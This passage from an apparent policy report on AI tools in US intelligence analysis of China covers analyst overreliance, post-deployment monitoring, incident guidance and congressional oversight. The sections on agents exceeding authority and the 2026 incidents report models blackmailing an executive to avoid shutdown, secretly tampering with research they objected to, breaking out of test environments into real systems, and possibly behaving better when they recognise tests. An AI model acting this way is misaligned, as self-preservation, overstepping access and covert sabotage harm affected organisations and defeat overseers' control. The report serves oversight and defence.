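| Right answers rejected | 45 | 180 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 80 | 30 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 20 | 70 |

If nobody reviewed the answers, 10% of those the agency used would be wrong. Review lowers this to only 8.6% in the trusting office, compared with 4% in the cautious one.

The cautious office lets through 50 fewer errors but rejects 135 more right answers. Its approach is better if accepting a wrong answer does more than 2.7 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Rejecting a right answer usually means someone has to redo the work by hand, so caution makes sense for a statement the president will read. It makes less sense for a warning of an attack on Taiwan, because rejecting a correct warning could be as harmful as accepting a false one.

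The overall acceptance rate can be misleading because it can match the tool's accuracy even when an analyst can't tell good answers from bad. Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time and an analyst accepts 90% of its answers at random. Out of 1,000 answers, the analyst will accept about 90 of the 100 wrong ones and reject about 90 of the 900 right ones. The difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers is a measure of how well analysts tell them apart. It is zero for the random analyst, 15 percentage points for the trusting office and 50 for the cautious one.

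Reliance on long answers is harder to measure because an analyst may accept 18 claims in a summary and delete two. The agency then has to count claims instead of whole answers.

A more accurate tool can also make analysts less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with systems that were always highly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose a new version of the tool is right 95% of the time, and the cautious office, now seeing fewer mistakes, starts accepting 80% of the wrong answers. It would accept 40 wrong answers in every 1,000 answers, up from 30 with the less accurate tool.

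### Experiments with aircraft identification

Horowitz and Kahn tested how people respond to AI advice in a simple military task. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person practised telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tail, then had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten more, with some features hidden.

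After most of these judgments, the person saw an adviser's recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing them, and whether its advice was right.

People with a moderate background in AI relied on it most. They had a 25% chance of changing their answer after seeing AI advice, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

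The curve shows how much advice changed people's answers, but not how often it misled them, since changing an answer after good advice is sensible. The estimate for people with the most experience is also uncertain, because about three-quarters of the answers came from people who scored below 0.31 on an index of AI background that runs from 0 to 1.

People changed their answers more often for a human adviser than for an AI one when told the adviser had been extensively tested, but more often for the AI when told the adviser was still in testing. So if an agency gives analysts an unfinished tool, warning them that it is experimental may not make them cautious enough.

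In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. For the easier aircraft, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, the cadets followed the AI's wrong advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2% of the time.

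The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while that description made almost no difference to the comparison group. An agency would want its analysts to respond to testing as the cadets did, because few analysts can judge a model's design and so they have to depend largely on what testers found.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' better results, but say they can't prove it. The cadets may also have done better because they were more skilled at identifying aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the comparison group got 52%, barely better than guessing between two options. Someone who can't do a task has good reason to take advice. The estimates adjust for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. Once the researchers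 accounted for the difference between the two groups, a person's AI background did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably greatly exaggerates underreliance, because it seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice and who had nothing to change.

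Everyone in these experiments made their own judgment before they saw the AI's. An analyst who starts with a draft from one of the CIA's planned AI "co-workers" would skip that step, and might accept more errors than the cadets did.

### Experiments with language models

The advisers in the aircraft experiments only classified planes as friendly or hostile. A language model writes fluent paragraphs, which makes its mistakes harder to notice.

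*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted plausible false statements in a chatbot's answers and recorded how people used their mouse and keyboard. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), which summarises the experiment, reports that 77 participants were asked to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip.

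People who accepted few of the false statements tended to read the task carefully at the start, check the chatbot's response and then work more independently. People who accepted many often skipped that initial reading, pasted in whole paragraphs and kept returning to the chatbot's answer. Some hesitated over a false statement and then accepted it anyway.

An agency could look for similar patterns in its own records, such as an analyst pasting a page of machine text into a report without opening any of its sources. But pasting text isn't a mistake if the text is right, and planning a trip is very different from assessing China's intentions. These patterns are more useful as a reason to review an analyst's work than as a measure of its quality.

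Confident wording also increases reliance. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), people relied on about 65% of answers that expressed certainty. The researchers estimated how often a person would rely on a wrong answer by multiplying reliance rates like this one by how often each model was confidently wrong. The result was nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. Both models are old, so the figures matter less than the method, which an agency could apply to its current tools.

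The reliance tests did not include Mandarin because the models' Mandarin answers rarely contained expressions of doubt. If newer models have the same fault, an analyst who queries a tool in Mandarin will get few verbal clues that an answer is a guess.

A language model may also talk its user into a conclusion. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites an experiment with 900 people in which GPT-4, when given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive on political topics than human debaters. An analyst who argues with a chatbot about whether Beijing is bluffing could be persuaded to drop a view that the evidence supports.

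### Delegation and the loss of skill

Some reliance on work one can't check is normal in intelligence. As Martin explains in the CIA's journal, policymakers delegate work they can't do themselves to reduce uncertainty and gain an advantage over competitors. For example, a president can benefit from reading an intercepted Chinese message without knowing how to intercept one.

The same reasoning supports letting an analyst delegate work to a language model. If a tool can summarise 10,000 purchasing notices in the time an analyst takes to read 50, its summaries may reduce uncertainty more than the analyst's own reading would, even if they contain some mistakes. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), another article in the same journal, goes much further and proposes that people and AI work together so closely that collection, analysis and dissemination happen at the same time. That would be fast but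 would leave little time to check anything before it was disseminated.

Policymakers who rely on analysts are safer in one important respect than analysts who rely on a model to read for them. A president who doubts a report can question the analyst who wrote it or ask another agency, and somebody in the chain knows how to do the work. An analyst who delegates reading to a model may be the last person in the chain who could have spotted a mistake.

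Some intelligence professionals worry that analysts who stop doing the basic work will lose the skill to check it. Pfaff (2026), a researcher at the government's National Intelligence University, warns of this in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, published in the same CIA journal. She argues that AI may reduce the back-and-forth with mentors through which junior analysts learn to think analytically and develop judgment. She also argues that before there is a draft to check, AI has already shaped how the analyst frames the problem and which options they consider. For example, an analyst who asks a tool for the three most likely explanations of a naval exercise may never consider a fourth.

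Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, adds in *Judgment Under tempo* that systems rewarding speed can gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain, and that this rarely causes an immediate error. If the cautious office lost its skill over five years and came to accept wrong answers as often as the trusting office, the errors it let through would rise from 30 to 80 per 1,000 answers. The tool's test scores wouldn't change, so an agency that tested only the tool would miss the decline.

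Pfaff's article includes no measurements of skill loss, so it isn't clear how fast the loss happens or how much it matters. The objection also applies only to skills that people need to check the tool's output. Analysts who can't read Chinese have always depended on linguists, so they lose no skill when a machine does the rough translation instead.

The danger is greater for the linguists. They learn by translating routine documents, which an agency is likely to hand to a machine first. If the agency then trains fewer linguists, eventually nobody may be left who would notice that a tool had put the word "peaceful" back into a speech about reunification with Taiwan. The delegation argument therefore holds only while the agency keeps enough people who can still do the work.

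An agency could keep some routine work for people even when a machine does it well. For example, new linguists could translate one document in ten before seeing the machine's version. The agency could also test its staff each year on cases they must handle without AI. If scores fell, it would know that staff were losing skill before this led to a serious mistake.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

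The best-supported way to reduce overreliance is to make analysts form their own judgment first. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs encourage people to think critically about a system's output and verify it independently. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites earlier research which found that "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people think before they accept an answer, can reduce overreliance.

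An analyst might write down a 20% chance that China is preparing a blockade and then open the tool's draft, which puts it at 70%. The analyst should find out which evidence accounts for the difference. The analyst should not give the tool the first estimate, because Allen and Peterson found that models shift their conclusions towards the answer a user seems to want. If the tool had the estimate, its agreement would be weak evidence that the estimate was right.

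Forming a judgment before seeing the tool's answer takes time, because the analyst has to read at least some of the evidence. An agency could require this step for key judgments and a random sample of everything else. The step also gives analysts practice in skills they might otherwise lose.

The evidence for training is weaker. *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026) argues that analysts need basic AI literacy but not the specialised skills to build the tools. Pfaff also recommends teaching analysts about hallucinations, bias and overconfidence. Both recommendations are sensible, but neither is evidence that training works. The cadets' results are encouraging, but the experiment didn't compare trained cadets with untrained ones.

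Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a little training could make wary beginners overconfident. This is only a possibility, since the curve is based on comparing different people, not on tracking the same people as they learn. An agency could test this by measuring analysts' two acceptance rates before and after a course.

Showing analysts a tool's confidence helps only if that confidence is calibrated. If the tool reports high confidence in wrong answers, showing it will make overreliance worse. A measured accuracy rate, such as "right on 83% of blurry scans in the last test", is safer than letting analysts judge from the model's wording. The evidence is mixed on whether explanations of a tool's output help. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people with little AI background. Other research cited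 in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* found that explanations can reduce overreliance.

Planted errors are the most direct way to measure reliance, because the agency knows in advance which answers are wrong. It could slip false statements into a small share of the tool's answers, record whether analysts accept them, and tell the analysts afterwards. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* used planted errors to measure overreliance but not to reduce it. The 2016 review offers some indirect support for using them to reduce overreliance, since people were more alert when a system's accuracy varied.

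The agency needs many planted errors to get a precise result. If an analyst accepts six out of 20, their true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 12% to 54%. If an office accepts 60 out of 200, the range narrows to about 24% to 37%, assuming the cases are independent. The method is therefore better for judging an office than one person.

Errors planted to test analysts have to resemble the tool's real ones. Analysts may easily catch an invented admiral but miss a coastguard ship counted as a warship, so a test that relied on errors like the first would overstate how careful they are. The agency also has to record how often analysts reject correct answers, in case the planted errors teach them to distrust everything. It must remove every planted error before a report leaves the office, which makes the method risky in a crisis.

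### What a human in the loop guarantees

Officials often promise to keep "a human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve a system's output or action before it takes effect. This guarantees someone a chance to stop a mistake and makes it easier to hold a particular person accountable, as ICD 505 requires.

Having a human in the loop doesn't guarantee that the person will catch any errors. If a tool gave 1,000 answers and 100 were wrong, an analyst who approved them all without reading them would be a human in the loop, and all 100 errors would get through. To catch errors, the analyst needs access to the original sources, enough time and skill to check them, and a manager who won't punish them for rejecting an answer and missing a deadline.

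Kahn and colleagues point out that if an organisation's procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the results can be bad even if no individual is biased towards the machine. An agency that offers human review as a safeguard should therefore be able to show how often its reviewers accept wrong answers.

Human approval also doesn't prevent errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gave them no alert to approve or reject. The aircraft experiments couldn't measure these errors.

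## Monitoring AI systems after deployment

When an agency approves an AI tool, it approves a particular model that reads particular material with particular permissions. All three can change within weeks, so the agency has to keep checking the tool for as long as analysts use it.

### Why approval expires

Suppliers replace their models often, and test scores for one version may not apply to the next. An agency that runs its own copy of a model can choose when to update it, but if it uses a supplier's service, the supplier may change the model without warning. The agency's own staff can also change a tool's behaviour by rewriting its instructions or connecting it to a different collection of documents.

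The material an AI tool analyzes can change after deployment even if the model doesn't. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, lists this "data drift" among the AI failures that can happen without an attacker. If the Chinese military renumbered its missile brigades, a tool that had passed its tests on the old numbers might start assigning launchers to the wrong units. China could also plant false material after an intelligence agency had finished checking for interference.

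An AI agent's permissions tend to grow. An office might start with an agent that searches public Chinese websites, give it access to intercepted messages three months later, and then let it send messages to other offices. Each step may be reasonable, but an agent that can both read secrets and send messages can leak them, and nobody will have tested that combination.

An agency should renew its approval whenever the model, the material or the permissions change significantly. It also needs a fixed renewal date, because it may not notice some changes.

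### Routine monitoring

ICD 505 requires repeated testing and periodic audits but lets each agency decide how often to do them. Whatever the schedule, the agency should log who asked the tool a question, which documents the tool read and what it answered. For an AI agent, the log should also show every file the agent opened and every change it made, and the agent must not be able to edit the log.

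Keeping these logs conflicts with the advice to delete analysts' old questions so that a thief can't read them. One compromise is to delete the questions from the tool and keep a copy on a separate system that only a few people can open.

A version record shows when each office used each combination of model, instructions and document collection. When any of the three changes, testers can rerun a fixed set of cases and compare the scores.

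Analysts' reports of bad outputs are valuable because analysts know their subjects and may notice mistakes a general reviewer would miss. But the number of reports is a poor measure of the tool's quality. If it falls from 30 a month to five, the tool may have improved, or analysts may have stopped checking its outputs.

The agency also needs a way to withdraw a tool. It could go back to the previous version, block the tool from one subject, or switch it off. It should decide in advance what would trigger each step and who can order it, because managers will be reluctant to lose a popular tool during a crisis. Practicing such decisions also helps. In-Q-Tel runs 60-minute role-playing exercises in which staff decide what to do about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting.

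### What a monthly sample can detect

Suppose a tool gets 2% of its summaries wrong, which the agency considers acceptable. Each month, reviewers compare 200 randomly chosen summaries with the original documents. They will find an average of four errors a month, but sometimes more by chance, so the agency has to decide how many should raise an alarm.

If each of n summaries has an independent probability p of being wrong, the probability of exactly k errors is

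C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k summaries out of n. Adding up the probabilities for eight errors or more gives the chance that an alarm set at eight will sound. The table shows this chance for three possible alarm levels.

| Errors that raise the alarm | If the true error rate is 2% | If it rises to 3% | If it rises to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 21% | 56% | 94% |
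| 8 | 5% | 25% | 79% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 8% | 55% |

An alarm threshold of eight is reasonable. If the tool's true error rate stayed at 2%, the agency would get a false alarm about once every 20 months. If the rate rose to 5%, the agency would have about a 95% chance of an alarm within two months. An alarm doesn't prove that the tool has got worse, so the agency should then draw a second sample and look for a common cause of the errors. At a true error rate of 2%, two alarms in a row would happen only about once in 400 tries.

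If the error rate rose from 2% to 3%, it would take about four months, on average, to trigger an alarm. The agency can notice small changes sooner by also keeping a running total of errors. Over six months, reviewers would find about 36 errors instead of 24, which would rarely happen by chance if the rate were still 2%.

These figures assume that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only two-thirds, a tool with a 5% error rate will appear to have an error rate of about 3.3%, and the alarm will sound in only 35% of months.

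A fault that affects only one subject is also easy to miss. Suppose the tool writes 10,000 summaries a month, 200 of them about China's missile force, and a fault makes half of those 200 wrong. The overall error rate rises by only about one percentage point, to about 3%. A separate sample of 50 missile summaries would contain about 25 errors, enough to reveal the fault. An agency should therefore take separate samples for the subjects where errors do most harm.

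### Agents that exceed their authority

Checking a sample of an AI agent's answers won't reveal that it opened files without permission, because the answers may be right. The public evidence that models sometimes exceed their authority comes from experiments and several incidents in 2026.

*The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave a model control of an email account at a fictional company. The model read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic then tried similar scenarios on 16 models from several developers. Most showed some tendency to blackmail, and in other scenarios some models leaked confidential information.

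Later work reduced this behaviour but also showed that good test results can be misleading. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations, but its rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. Anthropic trained its released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved far more often than some later Claude models. An agency that vets models repeatedly should therefore write new scenarios each time, since a supplier may have trained its model on something close to the old ones.

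*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in a simulated research project that the AI had objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly tampered with the work in 11 of 20 runs, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 did so in one of 20, and the other ten models never did. Most of the models sometimes made unauthorised changes but told the team about them, and organisations can deal with disclosed changes much more easily than secret ones.

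These rates don't predict how often models misbehave in ordinary use, because Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and developed the scenario by trying it on some of the models. A model that never tampered in 20 runs could still have a true tampering rate as high as 14% in that scenario.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own tests, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a final count of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The testers had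 told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet.

The UK AI Security Institute reported a further case in August. In nine of its 43 test runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This time the testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. Better training may explain it, or the newer models may have recognised that they were being tested.

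Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to a failure of operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

The incidents show that models can exceed their authority on real systems and that a leading developer can take months to notice. One of Anthropic's four cases happened in January, and the company found it in August. But the incidents are weak evidence of how often this would happen in an intelligence agency, because the models were carrying out hacking exercises with their usual cyber safeguards switched off, which is very different from summarising Chinese purchasing notices.

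Classified networks are also normally separate from the internet, which would prevent a model from reaching an outside company but wouldn't stop it from opening the wrong files inside the network. The separation also depends on correct configuration, which failed in Anthropic's four cases. No US intelligence agency appears to have publicly reported an incident of this kind on a classified system, but an agency would probably keep one secret.

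### NSA's incident guidance

The guidance that NSA and two civilian bodies issued in October 2026 is the government's most detailed public advice on such incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator set. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident. (CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks.)

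NSA says an agent might cause harm by, for example, moving sensitive data, getting around restrictions to use systems without authorisation, or exploiting a security weakness to break into a system.

The guidance divides its ten practices into five stages:

- Prepare: give agents only the access they need, tell them clearly what the task includes, limit their network connections to an approved list, and build a fast way to stop them. Staff should also agree on a scale of severity and hold drills.
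- Detect: watch for unexpected activity, and check that the monitoring itself works.
- Respond: collect and keep evidence, and shut down the unwanted activity.
- Recover: confirm that the controls now hold before letting the agent resume work.
- Report: coordinate with anyone affected, notify the government, and share information publicly.

One piece of advice is to assume that AI agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in a system's setup. An agency that followed this advice would put more than one barrier between an AI agent and a database of human sources.

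*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that federal guidance warns against relying only on other AI systems to monitor agents. The president of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that leading companies do almost exactly that, because their tests produce more data than people can read. An agency would also have more logs than its staff could read. It could use software to flag unusual activity, have people review the flagged activity and a random sample of the rest, and occasionally stage a harmless violation to see whether anyone notices. Johnson also reports that the guidance recommends involving senior leaders more in decisions to pause or restart a project.

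This voluntary guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test advanced AI, but the agencies say the practices may also apply to organisations that use such AI. NSA calls the practices particularly crucial for people protecting national security systems in the Department of War and its contractors. The department includes NSA and NGA but not the CIA.

The definition of a control incident excludes actions that an adversary caused, for example by hiding instructions in a document. An agency that finds an AI agent copying files may not know at first whether China caused this, so its cybersecurity and AI staff should start the investigation together. The definition may also miss a tool that regularly leaves out evidence of Chinese military preparations. Such a tool might break no rule about access but could still mislead a president.

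Who should do what after an incident is also unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users as future work.

### AI agents as a counterintelligence matter

Graves, who chairs intelligence and security studies at The Citadel, proposes that agencies treat trusted AI agents as a counterintelligence matter. The proposal covers only systems that have access to sensitive material, some freedom to act, influence over what the agency believes, and inner workings that are hard to inspect. Graves leaves hallucinations, poor test scores and ordinary software weaknesses to other specialists.

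Under this proposal, each agency would have an officer with a security clearance, a counterintelligence background and enough technical knowledge to understand a model audit. The officer would have three main jobs.

The officer would regularly review which agents had used which data and which reports they had helped to write. The review would also compare how an agent behaved in important work and in routine work. Graves expects most oddities to have innocent explanations.

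The officer would also re-vet each model periodically, as agencies do with cleared staff. Each review would cover new threats, changes in the model's training, and failures developers had discovered since the last one.

If a model turned out to be faulty, the officer would find out which judgments it had influenced and have analysts reassess them. Graves points out that a company can repair its model but can't recall an intelligence assessment or work out which secret operations a mistake may have affected.

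Graves's sharpest example of her concern is Kim Philby, who spied for the Soviet Union while running the anti-Soviet section of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. He could influence what MI6 believed about the Soviet Union as well as steal MI6's secrets. An AI tool that selects and ranks reports on China has a similar influence, even if it has no secret motive.

### Where the comparison with human insiders fails

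The idea of an AI insider is older than Graves's article. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) applied the methods of personnel security to AI. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, argued that security specialists mostly ignored AI while AI experts mostly ignored insiders. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memo from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, goes further and calls the two kinds of risk "functionally indistinguishable".

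The comparison between an employee and an AI agent works well for access, because both can misuse files they have permission to open. Limiting access and reviewing logs therefore makes sense for both. Apollo Research also found that most definitions of an insider refer to a person or to personnel, so programmes designed to catch insiders may not cover AI models.

The comparison with human spies is less useful for catching a misbehaving model. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests, and investigators caught him partly by examining his finances. The FBI identified Robert Hanssen, who also spied for Moscow, with evidence from a Russian source. A model has no bank account and, unless someone has tampered with it, no foreign handler who might expose it. The threat of prison, which deters some people, also has no obvious equivalent for a model.

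An officer who passed a background check two years ago is still the same person, but an updated model may behave quite differently from the one the agency vetted. Each new version therefore needs vetting before analysts use it, even if the last scheduled check was a week earlier.

A faulty model can also do more damage at once than a human spy, who rarely has access to the work of dozens of offices. If 40 offices use the same model, they may all start making the same mistake on the same day.

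An agency can examine a model in ways it could not examine a person. It can pause the model, copy it, and give the copy the same documents a thousand times to see when it leaves something out. Graves describes an Anthropic technique that partly translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Its results suggested that two models identified situations as possible tests more often than their written answers indicated. But the translation is incomplete, and an agency would need the supplier's cooperation to use such a technique on a commercial model.

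The comparison could also lead agencies to suspect betrayal when a tool has only made a mistake. A tool that drops a document has probably just made an error, and a counterintelligence officer who investigated every such case would have little time for anything else. It would be sensible for technical staff to look at each problem first and call in counterintelligence if an agent had exceeded its permissions, hidden what it did, or made errors that consistently favoured Beijing.

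### A recall after six months

Reassessing past judgments is the most useful part of Graves's proposal, and it depends on records an agency must start keeping before anything goes wrong. Suppose an agency installs a new version of its Chinese summarising tool on March 1, and on September 1 a linguist notices that the tool has been writing "delivered" where some notices said missiles were "to be delivered". Some reports may therefore have counted planned missiles as existing ones.

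The agency confirms that the previous version handles the phrase correctly and reverts to that version. Staff then use the following records to narrow down which reports were affected. All the numbers are invented.

| Record | What it tells the agency | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Log of outputs | What the tool wrote in the six months | 60,000 summaries |
| Version record | Which summaries came from the new version | 48,000 summaries |
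| Stored Chinese originals | Which of those notices contain the phrase | 1,900 summaries |
| Linguists' comparison with the originals | Which summaries got it wrong | 240 summaries |
| Draft histories and endnotes | Which published reports used those summaries | 21 reports |
| Text of the 21 reports | Which reports repeat the mistake | 8 reports |
| Endnotes of later reports | Which later reports copied it from those eight | 3 more reports |

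The agency has 11 reports to correct. In nine of them the error affects only a detail, but in the other two the main judgment depended on the number of missiles, so analysts have to reconsider the whole argument.

The monthly sample could easily have missed this fault, because the 240 bad summaries added only half a percentage point to the tool's error rate. If the rate rose from 2% to 2.5%, an alarm set at eight errors would sound in about 13% of months, and there would be more than a 40% chance that it never sounded in the six months.

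The record that links summaries to reports saves the most work. Suppose the agency published 700 reports on China's military in those six months, and each takes two hours to recheck. Rechecking 21 reports would take 42 hours, while rechecking all 700 would take 1,400. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that organisations that can't tell how far an incident extends may suspend many more systems than they need to.

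Staff should also test the search. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 test records and missed one of the four cases. The company then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had an AI model review the 9.2 million the scan flagged. This wider search found all four known incidents and no others as serious. The agency in the example should check that its search finds the summary that first alerted the linguist.

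Recalling reports is harder if the tool left documents out, because no endnote would cite them. The agency would have to rerun the old searches with a corrected tool on the documents it held at the time. It can do this only if it saved the searches and the date each document arrived. Analysts would then judge whether the missing documents would have changed each report.

Several groups need to know about the fault, and some of them should hear before the agency has finished counting:

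- The analysts who use the tool need to stop relying on the affected summaries and check any drafts in progress.
- The agency's chief AI officer needs to decide whether to withdraw the tool, and can use the intelligence community's registry of models to find other agencies with the same version.
- Security and counterintelligence staff need to consider whether someone caused the fault deliberately.
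- The supplier needs enough information to repair the model, without learning which secret documents revealed the problem.
- Everyone who received one of the 11 reports needs a correction, including any allied governments.

The correction should give the old statement, the new one and the effect on the judgment. A notice marked only "revised" would leave readers to find the difference themselves. The main judgments of two reports may change, so the agency should warn readers at once that it is reassessing those reports. If an official has used the missile count in a decision, someone should call that official, because people don't always reread a report they have already acted on.

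## Oversight from outside the agency

When an agency tests, monitors and corrects its own AI tools, the managers who report that a tool is reliable may be the same people who chose it and asked Congress to pay for it. Outsiders can check their claims, but few people can both see the classified evidence and publish it.

### Who can check, and how

| Who | What they can see | What they can compel | What secrecy prevents |
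|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general | Classified records, staff and the tool itself | Cooperation from the agency, and documents from companies | Publishing most of their findings |
| Congressional intelligence committees | Classified reports and briefings | Testimony and documents, and they can cut a tool's funding | Debating most of what they learn in public |
| Courts | The evidence in a particular case | Disclosure of evidence and an end to unlawful conduct | Many lawsuits, because people can't prove that a secret programme affected them |
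| Privacy officers | Records of how the agency handles personal information | Usually nothing, because they advise | Telling the public about most problems |
| Outside evaluators | Commercial models, and whatever an agency shows them | Nothing | Testing on classified documents, unless they have clearances |
| Suppliers | How they trained and tested the model | Only what their contracts allow | Seeing how the model fails on classified work |

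An inspector general audits and investigates an agency and reports to its head and to Congress. The CIA, NSA and NGA each have one, and another covers the whole intelligence community. If an agency reported that its purchasing-notice tool was wrong 2% of the time, an inspector general could check that figure by having other linguists compare summaries from the tool's logs with the Chinese originals. The Director of National Intelligence can stop a review by the community-wide inspector general to protect vital national security interests, but must give the congressional intelligence committees the reasons within seven days. No inspector general appears to have published an error rate for an AI tool that analysts use on China.

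The intelligence committees can demand test results and refuse to fund a tool that performs badly. But a small number of members and staff oversee 18 agencies, and they can't request results from tests they don't know about. Rick Crawford, chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said that the concealed nature of intelligence work gives the committee a "heightened responsibility" to oversee it rigorously (House Intelligence Committee, 2026).

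Courts are better at deciding whether an agency acted lawfully than whether its AI is accurate. If a tool miscounts Chinese missiles, probably nobody would have grounds to sue. Someone who thought AI had wrongly flagged their messages would have to show that the agency had read them, and the government can ask a judge to exclude evidence that contains state secrets. Courts can do more in disputes over contracts and public records.

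Privacy officers matter most when a tool handles information about Americans, such as emails between a Chinese official and an American professor, but these officers work for the agencies they advise. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is independent, but its mandate is counterterrorism, so most work on China falls outside it.

### What the law already requires

The main standing duty is in section 3334m of Title 50 of the US Code, whose text appears in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*. It requires the intelligence community's AI policies to specify when agencies should retrain or retire a model that performs badly, how they should enforce performance targets in contracts, and what documents they should give an auditor.

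Congress strengthened the law in December 2025. The community's chief AI officer must now set testing standards in proportion to risk, including benchmarks for common uses such as machine translation and detecting objects in images. Each agency head must also track and evaluate how well the agency's AI performs, whether the agency built it or bought it. The testing provisions don't authorise officials to make a supplier alter a model to favour a particular viewpoint. Congress also told ODNI to write standards for removing DeepSeek's application from the community's national security systems, with exceptions for research and national security.

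These duties give a committee specific things to ask for, such as the translation benchmark and each agency's score on it. But the law doesn't require agencies to publish their scores or to let anyone outside government run the test. It mentions "any auditor" without specifying who that should be.

### The 2027 intelligence bill

Congress writes an intelligence authorization act each year. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a title on AI. The committee approved the bill 14 to 3 in May, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

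Its most useful provision for overseers would require a classified report to the intelligence committees every six months on new uses of AI that agencies are considering. For each use, the report would cover the risks, the tests done, the tests still needed and whether the agencies can afford those remaining tests. The committees could then ask about a weak test before analysts rely on the tool.

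The provision has two gaps. It covers uses that agencies are considering for the coming year, so the committees might learn how a tool performed in early trials but never learn its error rate in daily work. It also relies on the executive branch's definition of "high-impact" uses, so a president could shorten the reports by narrowing that definition.

Other provisions deal with problems that agencies now handle largely by themselves:

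- Test quality: the community's chief AI officer would set up a process to review each agency's testing methods and benchmarks, and make sure they keep up with what the systems can do.
- Incidents: the same officer would have 180 days to set up a process for tracking compromises of AI systems' confidentiality, integrity or availability. A model that simply invents a fact might not count.
- AI agents: ODNI would have a year to review whether its controls on identity and access are adequate for agents, including whether it can trace each action to a cleared person. Until then, it couldn't let outside departments use intelligence information in their agents. The pause wouldn't apply to the intelligence agencies' own agents.
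- Targeting: AI output that could help select targets for lethal attacks would need a permanent label naming the model, its task and someone who can answer questions. This would probably cover a search for Chinese missile sites but not an assessment of Chinese politics.
- Escalation: IARPA would study how AI could accidentally escalate a conflict, for instance through a judgment that ignores other explanations or a decision too rushed for anyone to verify.

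The bill would also open a test-bed at NSA's AI security centre to university and private researchers, who could test commercial models there before release if the suppliers agreed. NSA could restrict what they publish only as much as needed to protect classified or proprietary information. This publication rule is good, but the researchers would be studying the security of commercial models, not how accurately an agency's finished tool handles the agency's own documents.

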